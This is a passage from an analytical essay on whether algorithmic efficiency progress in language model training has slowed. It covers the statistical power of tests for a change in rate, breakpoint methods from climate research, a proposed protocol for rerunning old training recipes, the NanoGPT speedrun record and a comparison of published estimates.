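| Both together | About 15× (from the yearly figure) | 1.57× |

In Patel and Han's study, the compute gains from data and model improvements appear not to multiply, as in the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues. The product of the separate gains is 44×, about three times the joint gain. Patel and Han regard the two kinds of improvement as largely independent because adding a data effect to a model effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores, but effects that add in scores don't necessarily multiply in compute.

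Other evidence suggests a similar split. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat project matched GPT-2's performance seven years later at about 1/600th of the cost. To explain the difference, Byrnes guessed at 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from better use of the hardware and 8× from data. He says he isn't an expert on training language models, but Patel and Han later also measured a larger gain from data than from model design.

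It is much less clear whether the data advantage holds at frontier scale. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste, and that large models do better with more text of lower average quality. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP in which most of the older web datasets were within 3× of each other in efficiency, although the researchers who ran it claimed 10× for their own new dataset. Patel and Han also point out that much research on model design went into making very large runs possible, a contribution that doesn't show up as a saving in compute.

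Counting better data reduces the concentration of the gains but doesn't remove it. If data had multiplied the 3,360× total by another 3×, the transformer's share would fall from 72% to 64%, and if data had added 12× instead, it would fall to 55%. The share is lower still at small scale, where Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total of about 76×, including data, better tokenizers and mixture of experts. The step from the LSTM to the retro transformer accounts for only about 6× of that, or roughly 40% in logarithms.

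There may also be many small algorithmic improvements that nobody has counted. A commenter on Byrnes's essay listed more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, and put the gain from one of them, the Muon optimizer, at about 2×. One of the paper's authors replied that the study covers only innovations up to the first half of 2023. The study therefore can't show whether progress has become more or less concentrated since then.

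The size of the typical step strongly affects how well anyone could detect a slowdown. The table divides the 0.66 doublings a year that large innovations supplied in the staircase example into steps of different sizes.

| Size of each step | Average time between steps | Chance variation in a five-year average (one standard deviation, in doublings a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | 5 years | 0.66 |
| 2× | 18 months | 0.36 |
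| 1.2× | 5 months | 0.19 |

A lower rate over five years is much stronger evidence of a slowdown if progress consists of many small gains than if it comes in 10× steps. Chance aside, data progress could still slow because, as Patel and Han note, better filtering can go only so far with a fixed stock of text. Most of the collections they compared come from the same archive of web pages, Common Crawl. They did not test whether synthetic data can extend that stock.

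## Testing whether the rate has changed

Ho and colleagues appear to be the only researchers who have directly tested whether algorithmic progress in language models sped up or slowed down. Their main equation has one constant rate for 2012 to 2023. To test for a change, they added a variable that is 0 for models published before a cutoff and 1 for later models, so that the halving time could differ before and after it. They tried five cutoffs, the start of each year from 2016 to 2020.

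### The cutoff-year test

The median halving time was shorter after each of the five cutoffs, meaning that progress was faster in the later period. The difference was large for the 2017 cutoff and small for the other four. Ho and colleagues concluded that they had no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, but that their test was under-powered and could have missed a smaller change. Their preprint had described the same pattern before they corrected their data.

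Even the 2017 result is doubtful. The data contain few models from before 2017, so the early rate depends on a small number of papers. Two one-time improvements, the transformer and the switch from whole words to pieces of words, also came soon after that cutoff and would have raised the later rate even if ordinary progress was steady. The agreement between the five cutoffs is weaker evidence than it seems, because all five comparisons divide the same models at different points.

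Ho and colleagues also used the test to explain why algorithms' share of total improvement had fallen. If the transformer was a pivotal step and later advances mattered less, or if innovation in general was slowing, the rate of algorithmic progress should have been lower after 2018. The estimated rate rose slightly, so they preferred the explanation that spending on compute had grown faster. The estimate supports this explanation only weakly, because the test could easily miss a moderate fall, and it provides no evidence about a slowdown that began after 2020.

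### How much noisier a change is than a rate

The standard error, or typical size of the error, is several times larger for an estimate of a change in the rate than for an estimate of the rate itself.

Suppose developers publish N models at regular intervals over W years. Each model's efficiency, in doublings, differs from the trend line by an independent random amount with standard deviation σ. A single straight line through the data gives a rate with a standard error of

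σ√12 / (W√N)

Now suppose the rate changes once, at a known date, and a fraction f of the record comes after it. The analyst fits two lines that meet at that date. The standard error of the difference between their slopes is

σ√3 / (W√N × [f(1 − f)]^1.5)

Dividing the second formula by the first gives 1/(2[f(1 − f)]^1.5), so the estimated change at the midpoint of the record has a standard error 4 times that of the overall rate. Comparing the two halves of the record gives the same answer. Each half covers half as many years, which doubles the error in its rate, and has half as many models, which multiplies the error by another 1.4. The difference between two equally noisy rates has a standard error 1.4 times that of either, so the combined factor is 2 × 1.4 × 1.4, or about 4.

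Ho and colleagues did not publish a standard error for the change between periods, so the one given here is a rough approximation based on their interval for the average rate. Their 90% interval for the halving time, 3.3 to 11.3 months, equals 1.06 to 3.64 doublings a year. A 90% interval is normally about 3.3 standard errors wide, so the standard error of the average rate is about 0.78 doublings a year. The standard error of a change in rate at the midpoint of the study period is about 3.1 doublings a year.

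| Years after the change, in an 11-year record | Error relative to the overall rate, if the two lines meet | Error relative to the overall rate, if they need not meet | Standard error of the change, in doublings a year, if the lines meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 4.0× | 4.0× | 3.1 |
| 4 | 4.5× | 5.0× | 3.5 |
| 3 | 5.7× | 7.2× | 4.4 |
| 2 | 8.7× | 13× | 6.8 |
| 1 | 21× | 37× | 16 |

The average rate in the same data is only about 2 doublings a year. To be significant at the usual 5% level, an estimated change has to be about 1.96 standard errors from zero, which is 6.1 doublings a year. If progress had run at 2 doublings a year until the midpoint and then stopped completely, the test would have detected the halt about 10% of the time. It would have detected a fall from 2 to 1 about 6% of the time, barely above its 5% false positive rate.

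If progress stopped completely, the average could be 2 only if the earlier rate was about 4. The test would miss even this larger change about three times in four.

Researchers usually want a test to have 80% power, which requires the true change to be about 2.8 times the standard error of its estimate. If the rate halves at the midpoint of the record, the average rate over the whole record is three quarters of the old rate, and the change is two thirds of that average. The standard error of the change can then be at most 24% of the average rate. The standard error of the change is 4 times that of the average rate, so the average rate needs a standard error of about 6%. The published estimate has a standard error of about 40%.

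On the same assumptions, closing that gap without a longer record would take about 45 times as many models, or more than 10,000 instead of about 230. If the number of new models each year stayed the same, it would take a record of about 39 years. A longer record helps because it contains more models and gives the two trends more time to separate after a change in slope.

### What the approximation ignores

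Several omissions probably make the real test weaker than these figures suggest:

- The models are not evenly spread over time, since few date from before 2017.
- The errors are correlated, both within papers and within eras.
- The interval comes from one preferred equation. The wider pooled interval, 1.7 to 22.5 months, implies a standard error of about 2.0 for the average rate and about 8 for a midpoint change.
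- The formula assumes that the analyst knew the date of the change in advance.

The approximation also ignores errors shared by both periods, and this more important omission makes it too pessimistic. Much of the uncertainty in the average rate comes from the scaling exponents. If the estimated data exponent is too low, the calculated rate of progress is too high by the same proportion before and after the cutoff. Such an error makes the average rate uncertain but can't make a constant rate appear to change.

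Suppose the exponents were known exactly and the errors were independent and evenly spread. With 230 models, a typical error of 0.22 in the loss and a yearly improvement of about 0.1, the average rate would have a standard error of about 4% instead of 40%. The standard error of a change in rate at the midpoint would be a little over 0.3 doublings a year. A test would then detect a fall from 2 to 1 doublings a year at the midpoint about 80% of the time. If the same fall came two years before the end of the record, the test would detect it only about a quarter of the time.

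Real data can't be this good, because an error in the exponent cancels out only if parameters and training data grew steadily. Ho and colleagues describe a sharp increase in compute around 2018 and 2019, followed by a return to the earlier pace. Suppose the true data exponent is 0.04 but the equation uses 0.03, which is off by one standard error of the published estimate, and the growth of training data rises by one log unit a year after the cutoff (an additional factor of 2.7). The additional data then lower the loss by more than the equation predicts, and the difference is absorbed by the date coefficient. The coefficient rises by 0.01, about a quarter of its estimated value of 0.038, and the analyst sees a speed-up that did not happen. When growth in training data slows again, the same error produces a false slowdown.

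The true standard error for a midpoint change is probably between 0.3 and 3.1, and nobody seems to have published a better figure. Because Ho and colleagues released their data and code, someone could estimate it by generating artificial losses for the real models, with the rate falling by half in a chosen year, and counting how often the cutoff-year test detected the change. They could also report an interval for the difference between the two rates, which would be more useful than separate intervals for two halving times.

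### When nobody knows the date

Analysts who suspect a slowdown often choose its date by looking at a graph for where the trend seems to bend. This makes false alarms much more likely, because random errors will always make even a constant trend seem to bend somewhere. If Ho and colleagues had tried five independent cutoffs, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would have been 23%. Their cutoffs overlap, so the real chance is lower, but still above 5%.

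When the date of a possible change is unknown, an analyst can calculate a test statistic (the estimated change divided by its standard error) for every plausible date and take the largest. The threshold for significance must then come from the distribution of that largest statistic when the rate never changes. Donald Andrews derived such thresholds for large samples in 1993, and Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach in 1998 to records with several changes at unknown dates.

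Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, applied this kind of test to temperature records that many people thought showed a recent acceleration. In one of these records, covering 1970 to 2023, the trend changed most sharply in 2012. The world warmed by 0.019 °C a year before then and by 0.029 °C a year afterwards, an increase of 53%. The test statistic was 1.53. To detect a change, it would have needed to reach 2.01 if they had chosen the date in advance, or 3.11 allowing for their search for the date. They found the higher threshold by simulating 100,000 records with steady warming. The statistic would have reached it only if the later rate had been more than double the earlier one.

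If a threshold of 3.11 applied to algorithmic progress, an estimated change at the midpoint would have to be 9.7 doublings a year to be statistically significant under the noisy approximation, compared with 6.1 if the date were known. Detecting a halved rate with 80% power would require a standard error of about 4% for the average rate, instead of the 6% required with a known date. The exact threshold would depend on the data, so these numbers only show roughly how much harder it is to detect a change when its date is unknown.

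Recent changes are the hardest to detect. Beaulieu and colleagues estimated that a surge beginning in 2015 would need to raise the warming rate by 133% to be detectable in 2024. A surge beginning in 2010 would need to raise it by 84% to be detectable in 2024, but only by 39% if the record ran to 2040. They also excluded the first and last 10% of the record when searching for a change, a common practice because estimates near the ends are unstable. In an 11-year record of language models, this would exclude the last 13 months, so the test couldn't show whether progress slowed this year.

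An analyst can choose the date in advance if there is a reason, independent of the trend itself, to expect a change. For example, a slowdown might follow a year in which laboratories ran out of a certain kind of training data or cut their research budgets. The lower threshold is legitimate only if the analyst chose that year before seeing that progress had slowed.

Errors that persist from year to year also cause false alarms. In temperature records, one warm year tends to follow another, so a run of them looks like a new trend. When Beaulieu and colleagues deliberately treated each year's deviation from the trend as independent, the method found several false changes after 1970, including a surge in 2012. Data on algorithmic progress probably have the same problem.

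Foster and Rahmstorf repeated the test with data through 2024 in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* (2026), and again found no significant change in the warming rate in the raw temperatures. When they reduced the noise by subtracting the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and variations in the sun's output, they found a change in 2013 or 2014 with over 99% confidence in all five datasets.

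This is encouraging for algorithmic progress, because an analyst could also remove known disturbances, such as a change in how developers split text into tokens. But the subtraction adds its own error. Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, considers the methods generally sound but points out that the tests don't account for uncertainty in the adjustment. Detecting a change in a past trend also doesn't mean that the new rate will last. Tandon (2026), in *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, reveals study*, quotes Beaulieu as saying that the acceleration in warming may be temporary.

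### Gradual slowing

Progress may slow gradually, for example because each year's improvements are slightly harder to find. An analyst can test for this by fitting a curve, usually a quadratic, instead of two straight lines. With evenly spread, independent data, the standard error of the change in rate from the start of the record to the end is about 7.7 times that of the average rate. A gradual fall from 2 doublings a year to 1 has about half the signal-to-noise ratio of a sudden one at the midpoint, because the average rates in the two halves of the record differ by only 0.5 doublings a year.

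A test can correctly reject a constant rate even if the model fitted in its place misdescribes how the rate changed. Foster and Rahmstorf fitted both a curve and a pair of joined lines to their adjusted temperatures, and both fits showed a significant acceleration. The curve gave a current warming rate of 0.25 to 0.29 °C per decade, depending on the dataset, and the joined lines gave 0.34 to 0.42 °C. Foster and Rahmstorf call these estimates incompatible, and note that a significant result is evidence against a constant trend but doesn't confirm the alternative.

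The choice would matter to a forecaster of algorithmic progress. If the rate fell steadily from 2 to 1 over ten years, an analyst who fits two joined lines would find a breakpoint near the middle, even though nothing special happened then. The fitted rate after the breakpoint would be higher than the true current rate, because the second line averages over several years of decline. The analyst would also conclude that progress had settled at a new constant rate when it was still slowing.

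### Choosing between trends by how well they predict

An analyst can fit several kinds of trend and compare them, instead of testing one change at a time. A more flexible trend always fits past data at least as well as one with a constant rate. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) allows for this by adding a penalty for each additional coefficient, equal to the logarithm of the number of data points. Two joined lines require two more coefficients than a single line, one for the change in rate and one for its date. With 230 models, the penalty for both is about 10.9, so the joined lines have the better BIC only if the test statistic is above about 3.3. This is stricter than the usual test for a change at a known date.

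Ho and colleagues chose their equation by cross-validation, which can also compare trends. Their preferred equation, which keeps the scaling exponents constant over time, explained about 91% of the variation in held-out models. Versions that let the exponents change did almost as well, explaining between 88% and 91%.

A rough calculation shows that a slowdown would barely change the cross-validation error. Suppose the rate halves for the last two years of an 11-year record. By the end, the newest models are one year of progress behind the constant trend, so their loss is about 0.1 higher than it predicts. Averaged over those two years, this adds about 0.004 to the mean squared error of 0.048. Models from those years make up less than a fifth of an evenly spread record, so the error for all the models rises by only 1% or 2%. Ho and colleagues regarded a much larger difference, between 0.042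 and 0.048, as unimportant.

Leaving out one model at a time also differs from forecasting, because the analyst can use later models to predict earlier ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses an expanding window instead. It is an analysis of capability scores rather than of algorithmic efficiency, but the method would work for either:

1. Fit each candidate trend to the early part of the record. Epoch AI used eight, from a straight line to a hyperbola that shoots up to infinity at a finite date.
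2. Predict all the later data and record the errors, especially those for the next six months.
3. Add one more observation to the early part and repeat.
4. Rank the trends by their average error, then remove single observations or short stretches of data to see whether the ranking changes.

A trend stayed in the group of best performers if it beat the top-performing trend in at least 5% of these altered datasets. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate technique rather than a formal test. A constant rate predicted best on one of its four measures, but Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before the suspected change and warned that it had limited power to detect a change.

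Expanding-window forecast tests are particularly slow to detect a recent slowdown. Until the fit includes some data from after the change, joined lines and a single line make nearly the same forecast and miss the change by about the same amount. The joined lines forecast better only after several models have come out at the lower rate and the analyst has still later models to predict. One should therefore expect the constant trend to forecast better whether progress has been steady or has recently slowed.

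### What an inconclusive test should do to a forecaster's belief

A finding of "no significant change" is good evidence that progress hasn't slowed only if the standard error is small enough that the test would probably have detected a slowdown.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that the rate fell from 2 doublings a year to 1 at a known midpoint, and a 70% chance that it stayed at 2. The estimated fall is then 1, the same size as the hypothesized slowdown. If the standard error is 3.1, this estimate is only about 1.05 times as likely under a slowdown as under a constant rate. Multiplying the prior odds of 3 to 7 by 1.05 gives a 31% probability of a slowdown. If the standard error is 0.3, the estimate is about 260 times as likely under a slowdown, and the probability rises to 99%.

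The table gives the forecaster's new probability of a slowdown for several possible results:

| Standard error of the change | Test estimates a fall of 1 | Test estimates no change | Test estimates a rise of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 31% | 29% | 27% |
| 1.0 | 41% | 21% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 99% | 0.2% | Under 0.1% |

With a standard error of 3.1, the test would miss a real slowdown about 94% of the time, so a forecaster who learns only that the change was not significant should lower the probability of a slowdown from 30% to 29.7%. With a standard error of 0.3, the same result should lower it from 30% to about 4%.

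A significant result from a very noisy test is also weaker evidence than it seems. At a standard error of 3.1 doublings a year, a significant fall is about twice as likely if the rate halved as if it didn't, so it would raise the probability of a slowdown only to 46%. To be significant, the estimated fall would have to be at least 6.1 doublings a year, three times the old rate, which would mean that algorithms were rapidly getting worse. Any significant result would therefore greatly exaggerate the size of a real slowdown.

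This example allows only two possibilities. A real forecaster would also consider smaller falls, a complete halt and a speed-up, but spreading the prior over these as well wouldn't make a noisy estimate more informative.

With data this noisy, forecasters' conclusions depend almost entirely on their prior beliefs. If one forecaster starts with a 10% probability of a slowdown and another with 60%, and both see an estimated fall of 1 with a standard error of 3.1, they will end at about 10.5% and 61%. With a standard error of 0.3, they would end at about 97% and 99.7%.

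## Experiments that could show a slowdown more clearly

To detect a halving of the rate, an analyst using published models would need to know the average rate to within about 6%, but the best published estimate has a standard error of about 40%. A more direct approach is to rerun old and new training recipes under the same conditions. A recipe is everything that shapes a training run apart from its size: the network design, the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule, and the rule for dividing compute between parameters and data.

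Rerunning old training recipes removes most of the errors in the historical record. The experimenter gives every model the same test, so quirks of formatting cancel out. The training compute is known rather than estimated from a paper. The experimenter also chooses it, so a recipe can't look better or worse because a strong laboratory decided how much compute to use. Training each recipe at several sizes gives its loss curve, so the analysis doesn't need a scaling exponent taken from other work. The remaining errors come from chance differences between runs, from tuning, and from the choice of recipes.

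Patel and Han's comparison of recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025 is the closest existing example. But they used only one recipe for each year and no more than 10¹⁹ FLOP, and they reported average gains rather than testing whether the rate of improvement changed.

### A protocol for rerunning old recipes

A series designed to detect a slowdown could work like this:

1. Choose each year's recipes by a rule fixed in advance, such as the best-performing open recipes published by the end of that year. Include at least two, from different groups.
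2. Train every recipe on the same text. In a separate set of runs, train one fixed recipe on each year's best public data, so that data progress has its own series.
3. Measure loss per byte of held-out text rather than per token, so that recipes with different tokenizers are comparable.
4. Give every recipe the same tuning effort, meaning the same settings to search and the same number of trials, and repeat the search at each compute level. Gundlach and colleagues matched learning-rate tuning across model sizes in this way.
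5. Train at several compute levels, such as 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP, with repeated runs at each.
6. Count operations directly, and record training time separately.
7. For each level, report how much less compute each year's recipes need than the previous year's to reach the same loss. Don't average across levels.

The separate levels help explain a slowdown. If the yearly gain shrinks at every level, progress in open recipes has slowed. If it shrinks only at the lower levels, researchers may have moved on to ideas that need scale. Ho and colleagues expected that recent innovations might bring little or no benefit at much smaller scales, and that some older ones would become obsolete at larger scales.

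### Adding innovations to a small GPT-2

Foley, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-e Guess*, tested single innovations rather than whole recipes. Epoch AI published a summary by Henry Josephson, a member of the team, which describes the test model as a GPT-2 scaled down from 1.5 billion parameters to about 165 million. (A revised version of the paper gives a range of 50 to 110 million.)

The team trained each variant for 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of a full run, and found when it matched the loss that the baseline had reached after 25,000 or 50,000 steps. They called an innovation compute-independent if it helped about equally at any scale, and compute-dependent if it helped little or even hurt at small scale but helped a lot at large scale.

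| Innovation | Group | Measured gain | Team's estimate from earlier papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Independent | 2.24× to 2.35× | 1.67× |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.42× to 1.54× | 1.7× |
| FlashAttention (a faster way to do the same attention calculation) | Independent | 0.71× to 0.81× | 2× to 4× |
| All three together | Independent | 3.03× to 3.14× | – |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory when the model is in use) | Dependent | 0.91× | 1× for training |
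| Sparse attention (each token attends to only some earlier ones) | Dependent | About 0.5×, from an unreliable version | 4.84× |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | Not tested | 7× to 11× |
| Transformer | Dependent | Not tested | 10× to 50× |

The experiment gives reasonable evidence that some innovations help small models, but much weaker evidence for the split into two groups. The team could run only one compute-dependent innovation properly, and nobody expected that one to save training compute. Their evidence that the others need scale comes from earlier papers.

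The revised paper also casts some doubt on the compute-independent group. The three innovations together gave 3.48× at about 50 million parameters but only 1.80× at about 110 million. The separate gains from layer normalization and rotary encoding also shrank. The models had not finished training, so the drop may be an artifact of stopping early. Even so, a series needs several compute levels, because a study at only one of these sizes would have reported a quite different gain depending on which size it used.

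The method of counting operations introduced a different kind of error for FlashAttention, of 0.3 to 0.5 doublings. FlashAttention leaves the mathematics unchanged, so its gain in operations should be about 1×. But the team calculated operations from how busy the chips were, and FlashAttention keeps them busier, so it appeared to use more operations even though training time fell from 330 minutes to 250.

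The three innovations together gained more than the product of their separate gains (2.37× to 2.79×), whereas Gundlach and colleagues found that combined gains fell well short of the product. Multiplying separate gains can therefore overestimate or underestimate the total, so testing whole recipes is safer.

In the Epoch AI summary, Josephson estimates that compute-dependent advances account for "perhaps ~99%" of the historical gain. That figure seems to come from comparing raw multipliers. Multiplying the literature estimates in the table gives roughly 340× to 2,700× for the compute-dependent group and 6× to 11× for the compute-independent group. Successive gains add up when measured in doublings, and by that measure the compute-dependent share is about three quarters.

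### The NanoGPT speedrun

The speedrun mentioned earlier is a public contest to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 as fast as possible. It may have produced the longest detailed series of efficiency records under nearly fixed rules. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) sets the task of reaching a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text using eight Nvidia H100 chips. Contestants may change almost anything except the data, but they must submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of 1%, that their average loss meets the target. The organizers changed the timing rules once, after the 21st record, and re-timed that record under the new rules (2.93 minutes became 3.00), so times from before and after the change can be compared.

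*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, written by a contestant who set several of the records, continues the record history to about October 2025. In a June 2026 social-media post, Wang (2026) reported a cut from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. The rates in the table are calculated from these times, and the later dates are approximate.

| Period | Record at the start | Record at the end | Doublings of speed per year |
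|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 45 minutes | 2.93 minutes | 5.9 |
| February to July 2025 | 3.00 minutes | About 3 minutes | About 0 |
| July to October 2025 | About 3 minutes | 2.33 minutes | About 1.4 |
| October 2025 to June 2026 | 2.33 minutes | 1.29 minutes | About 1.3 |

From February 2025 to June 2026, including the pause, the rate averaged 0.9 doublings a year, about 85% below the rate of the first eight months. The average speedup per record also shrank, from 1.20× for the first ten records after the baseline to 1.09× for the next ten. The sixteen changes behind the 2025 improvement each saved an estimated half a second to four seconds, or less than 3% of the run.

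The contest clearly slowed down, but this is probably weak evidence of a slowdown in the field. The baseline was an old design, and the early records came partly from adding known ideas. The second record, for example, came from tuning the learning rate and adding rotary position encoding. Any new contest that starts from an old recipe will probably progress quickly at first, while contestants add ideas that are already known.

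The pause shows how a short gap in progress can be mistaken for a lasting slowdown. In June 2025, an analyst would have seen five months with almost no progress, in a series with almost no measurement error. One reader of the contestant's post commented that the contest had seemed saturated after a 15× gain in about eight months, but turned out not to be.

The amount of effort changed too. The contestant who wrote the post works outside AI and did this in spare time. By 2026, companies were using AI agents on the task. Prime Intellect released the logs of about 10,000 runs by its agents, which were good at tuning and combining known methods but struggled to come up with new ideas. A change in the record rate could reflect a change in who is competing and how hard they are trying as easily as a change in how difficult improvements are to find.

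Speed is also an imperfect measure of compute. By the contestant's rough estimates, about a third of the time saved in the 2025 improvement came from engineering, such as loading data earlier, rather than from machine learning. The rules also fix the tokens, so better tokenizers don't count. In January 2025, when the record was 2.99 minutes, a run with a different tokenizer finished in 2.77 but didn't qualify.

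Few people seem to have studied the series as evidence about the rate of progress. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tests whether AI agents can reproduce the improvements behind 19 of the records. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* uses the contest to estimate an average rate. Neither seems to test whether the rate changed.

The 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2, from Karpathy's nanochat project, is also measured against a fixed target. In a note quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy converts it to about 2.5× a year. The comparison has only two endpoints, so it can't show whether the rate changed.

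### What small experiments miss

Jordan concedes that some speedrun methods probably won't work at larger scales, but offers one test. The contest's October 2024 recipe, scaled up to 1.5 billion parameters, matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's baseline. That is a 2.5× gain, whereas the recipe was about 3.5× faster than the baseline at the contest's own model size. Measured in doublings, the gain at twelve times the model size was roughly 70% as large, though the two comparisons use different measures. By 2025, frontier models were using roughly 100,000 to a million times as much compute as that run.

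*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) offers evidence on how large the experiments need to be. It lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used in the paper that introduced each one. About half used no more compute than training GPT-2 did. Nine used a negligible amount because, like FlashAttention, they do the same mathematics more efficiently. Among the rest, the compute per innovation grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38).

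At that rate, the typical experiment grows about 100-fold in five years. A series kept at a fixed small scale would therefore cover a shrinking share of new ideas, and its measured rate could fall even if the frontier was advancing as fast as before. That may not happen, since researchers may have used more compute simply because they had more. Barnett found that compute per innovation rose with the power of available hardware, and notes that researchers could probably have managed with less. His figures also exclude failed experiments and much of the later testing at scale.

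The top compute level may not have to match the frontier, though. Writing for Epoch AI, Josephson discusses Tom Davidson's objection that researchers might extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson replies that small experiments at a leading laboratory now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, and accepts that this is probably enough to spot promising compute-dependent ideas. At the speed of the first speedrun record, a hundred H100s would perform about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in a day, close to the protocol's top level.

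Cost limits how far the series could go beyond that. At Karpathy's price of about $3 per chip-hour and the same speed, 10¹⁹ FLOP costs about $25. Twelve runs at 10¹⁹ FLOP, twelve at 10²⁰ and three at 10²¹ would cost about $11,000 per recipe, or a little over $200,000 for twenty recipes. Running each recipe once at 10²³ FLOP would add $5 million. A single run at 10²⁶ FLOP, around the upper end of the range that Barnett's figures imply for frontier models in 2025, would cost about $250 million before any tuning.

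Unequal tuning could produce a false trend even in a well-funded experiment, because good settings change with scale. According to the nanochat documentation hosted by Mintlify, doubling the batch size (the amount of text processed per training step) made a run 5.2% faster, because the old value suited a smaller model. If experimenters tune recent recipes less well than older ones, perhaps because few people have used them yet, progress will appear to slow in the latest years. Tuning the older recipes less well has the opposite effect.

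Secret methods are harder to account for because outside experimenters, like Barnett, are limited to open models. If laboratories publish fewer of their best ideas, a series of open recipes will show a slowdown even if the laboratories' own progress has not slowed. A laboratory could rerun its own old recipes and publish the yearly gains without revealing the methods.

The protocol also covers only pre-training. Forethought explains that reinforcement learning would be much harder to test this way, because it comes after many other training stages, each with its own choices, and because nobody has proposed a clear measure of the broad generalization that probably makes it valuable.

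### How many recipes and years

The earlier formula for the standard error of an average rate, σ√12/(W√N), gives a rough size for the series. Here N is the number of recipes, spread evenly over W years, and σ is a recipe's typical distance from the trend, in doublings. Setting the standard error to 6% of the average rate r and rearranging gives

N = 12σ² / (0.06 r W)²

The table uses r = 0.65 doublings a year, which is Patel and Han's joint yearly gain of 1.57× from data and recipes at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

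| Typical distance from the trend (σ) | Recipes needed over 6 years | Recipes needed over 10 years | Years needed with one recipe a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 doublings (a factor of 1.2) | 14 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.5 doublings (a factor of 1.4) | 55 | 20 | 13 |
| 1 doubling (a factor of 2) | 220 | 80 | 20 |

Nobody has measured σ for a series like this, so the middle row is a guess. In the GPT-2 experiments, a loss difference of 0.01 was worth about 0.12 doublings, so chance variation between runs would have to be large to matter much. Tuning and the choice of recipe probably matter more, and the middle row allows for errors about as large as the FlashAttention miscount. On that assumption, two recipes a year for ten years would be enough. Recipes from past years count, so an experimenter could build much of the series at once. (The entry of 5 is too optimistic, because the formula treats σ as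 known, and five recipes can't establish it.)

These figures assume that the rate halved at the midpoint of the record, that the analyst knew the date in advance, and that the recipes' errors are independent. Relaxing the assumptions raises the numbers quickly:

- If the analyst doesn't know the date, the precision requirement tightens from 6% to about 4%, and the series needs a little over twice as many recipes.
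- If the same fall comes two years before the end of a ten-year record, it needs almost four times as many, or about 75 instead of 20.
- If the series leaves out data and tests recipes alone, Patel and Han's rate is only 0.31 doublings a year, and the series again needs more than four times as many.

Better measurement also can't remove the randomness in when improvements arrive. If the 0.65 doublings a year come from improvements of 1.2× that arrive at random, the difference between two consecutive five-year averages has a standard deviation of about 0.26 doublings a year from chance alone. The test requires a standard error of about 0.15. Even with perfect measurement, showing that improvements were arriving half as often would take a record of nearly 30 years, and longer if they were bigger and rarer. But an experimenter could find out much sooner that the last five years brought less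 progress than the five before.

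## What the estimates for 2023 to 2026 show

There is no long series of rerun training recipes for recent years, so the evidence comes from published models, benchmark scores and informed guesses. Most estimates published since 2024 are higher than the 3× a year that Ho and colleagues found for pre-training up to 2023. They also measure different things, so the rise could come from faster progress or from the change in what is measured.

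### The estimates side by side

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the rate of algorithmic efficiency progress from the time horizons published by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long people take to do them. The table shows this result and the other main estimates, converted to the factor by which the compute requirement falls each year.

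| Estimate | Data from | Held fixed | Yearly factor (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, pooled | 2012 to 2023 | Loss on benchmark text | 3.0× (1.4× to 130×, 90%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated experiments | 2012 to 2023 | Loss at frontier compute, against an LSTM | 2.1× (1.8× to 2.6×, sensitivity range) |
| Patel and Han, small experiments | 2019 to 2025 | Scores on fairly easy benchmarks | 1.6× |
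| Cunningham and colleagues | 2019 to 2026 | Loss of GPT-2 | 2.5× (from a 700× fall in training time) |
| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, prices | April 2024 to October 2025 | Score on GPQA-Diamond | 3.2× (1.5× to 6.8×, 90%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 2019 to 2025 | Time horizon | 3.5× (1.9× to 37×, 95%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | Up to November 2025 | Combined benchmark score | 6× (1× to 50×, across model families) |
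| The same, direct method | Up to November 2025 | Combined benchmark score | 10× (2× to 400×, across score levels) |
| The same, simple regression | Up to November 2025 | Combined benchmark score | 20× (7× to 40×, 95%) |
| Scher, median of direct estimates | 2023 to 2025 | Score on a benchmark index | 16× (expects 20× next year, 2× to 200×, 80%) |
| Anson Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | Early 2026 | Capability, counting all training compute | 10× (2× to 50×, 80%) |

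The central rates run from 1.6× to 20× a year, or 0.7 to 4.3 doublings, and most of the intervals overlap. Comparing rates in this table mostly means comparing methods rather than periods, so the table is weak evidence for either a speed-up (2.1× up to 2023, then 20×) or a slowdown (16× for 2023 to 2025, then 3.2× from April 2024).

Rounding can halve the top of an interval. Ho's review for Epoch AI gives 1.5× to 64× a year for the 2024 study, which matches the rounded halving times of 2 to 22 months in the study's abstract. The unrounded lower halving time is 1.7 months, which raises the top of the interval to about 130× a year.

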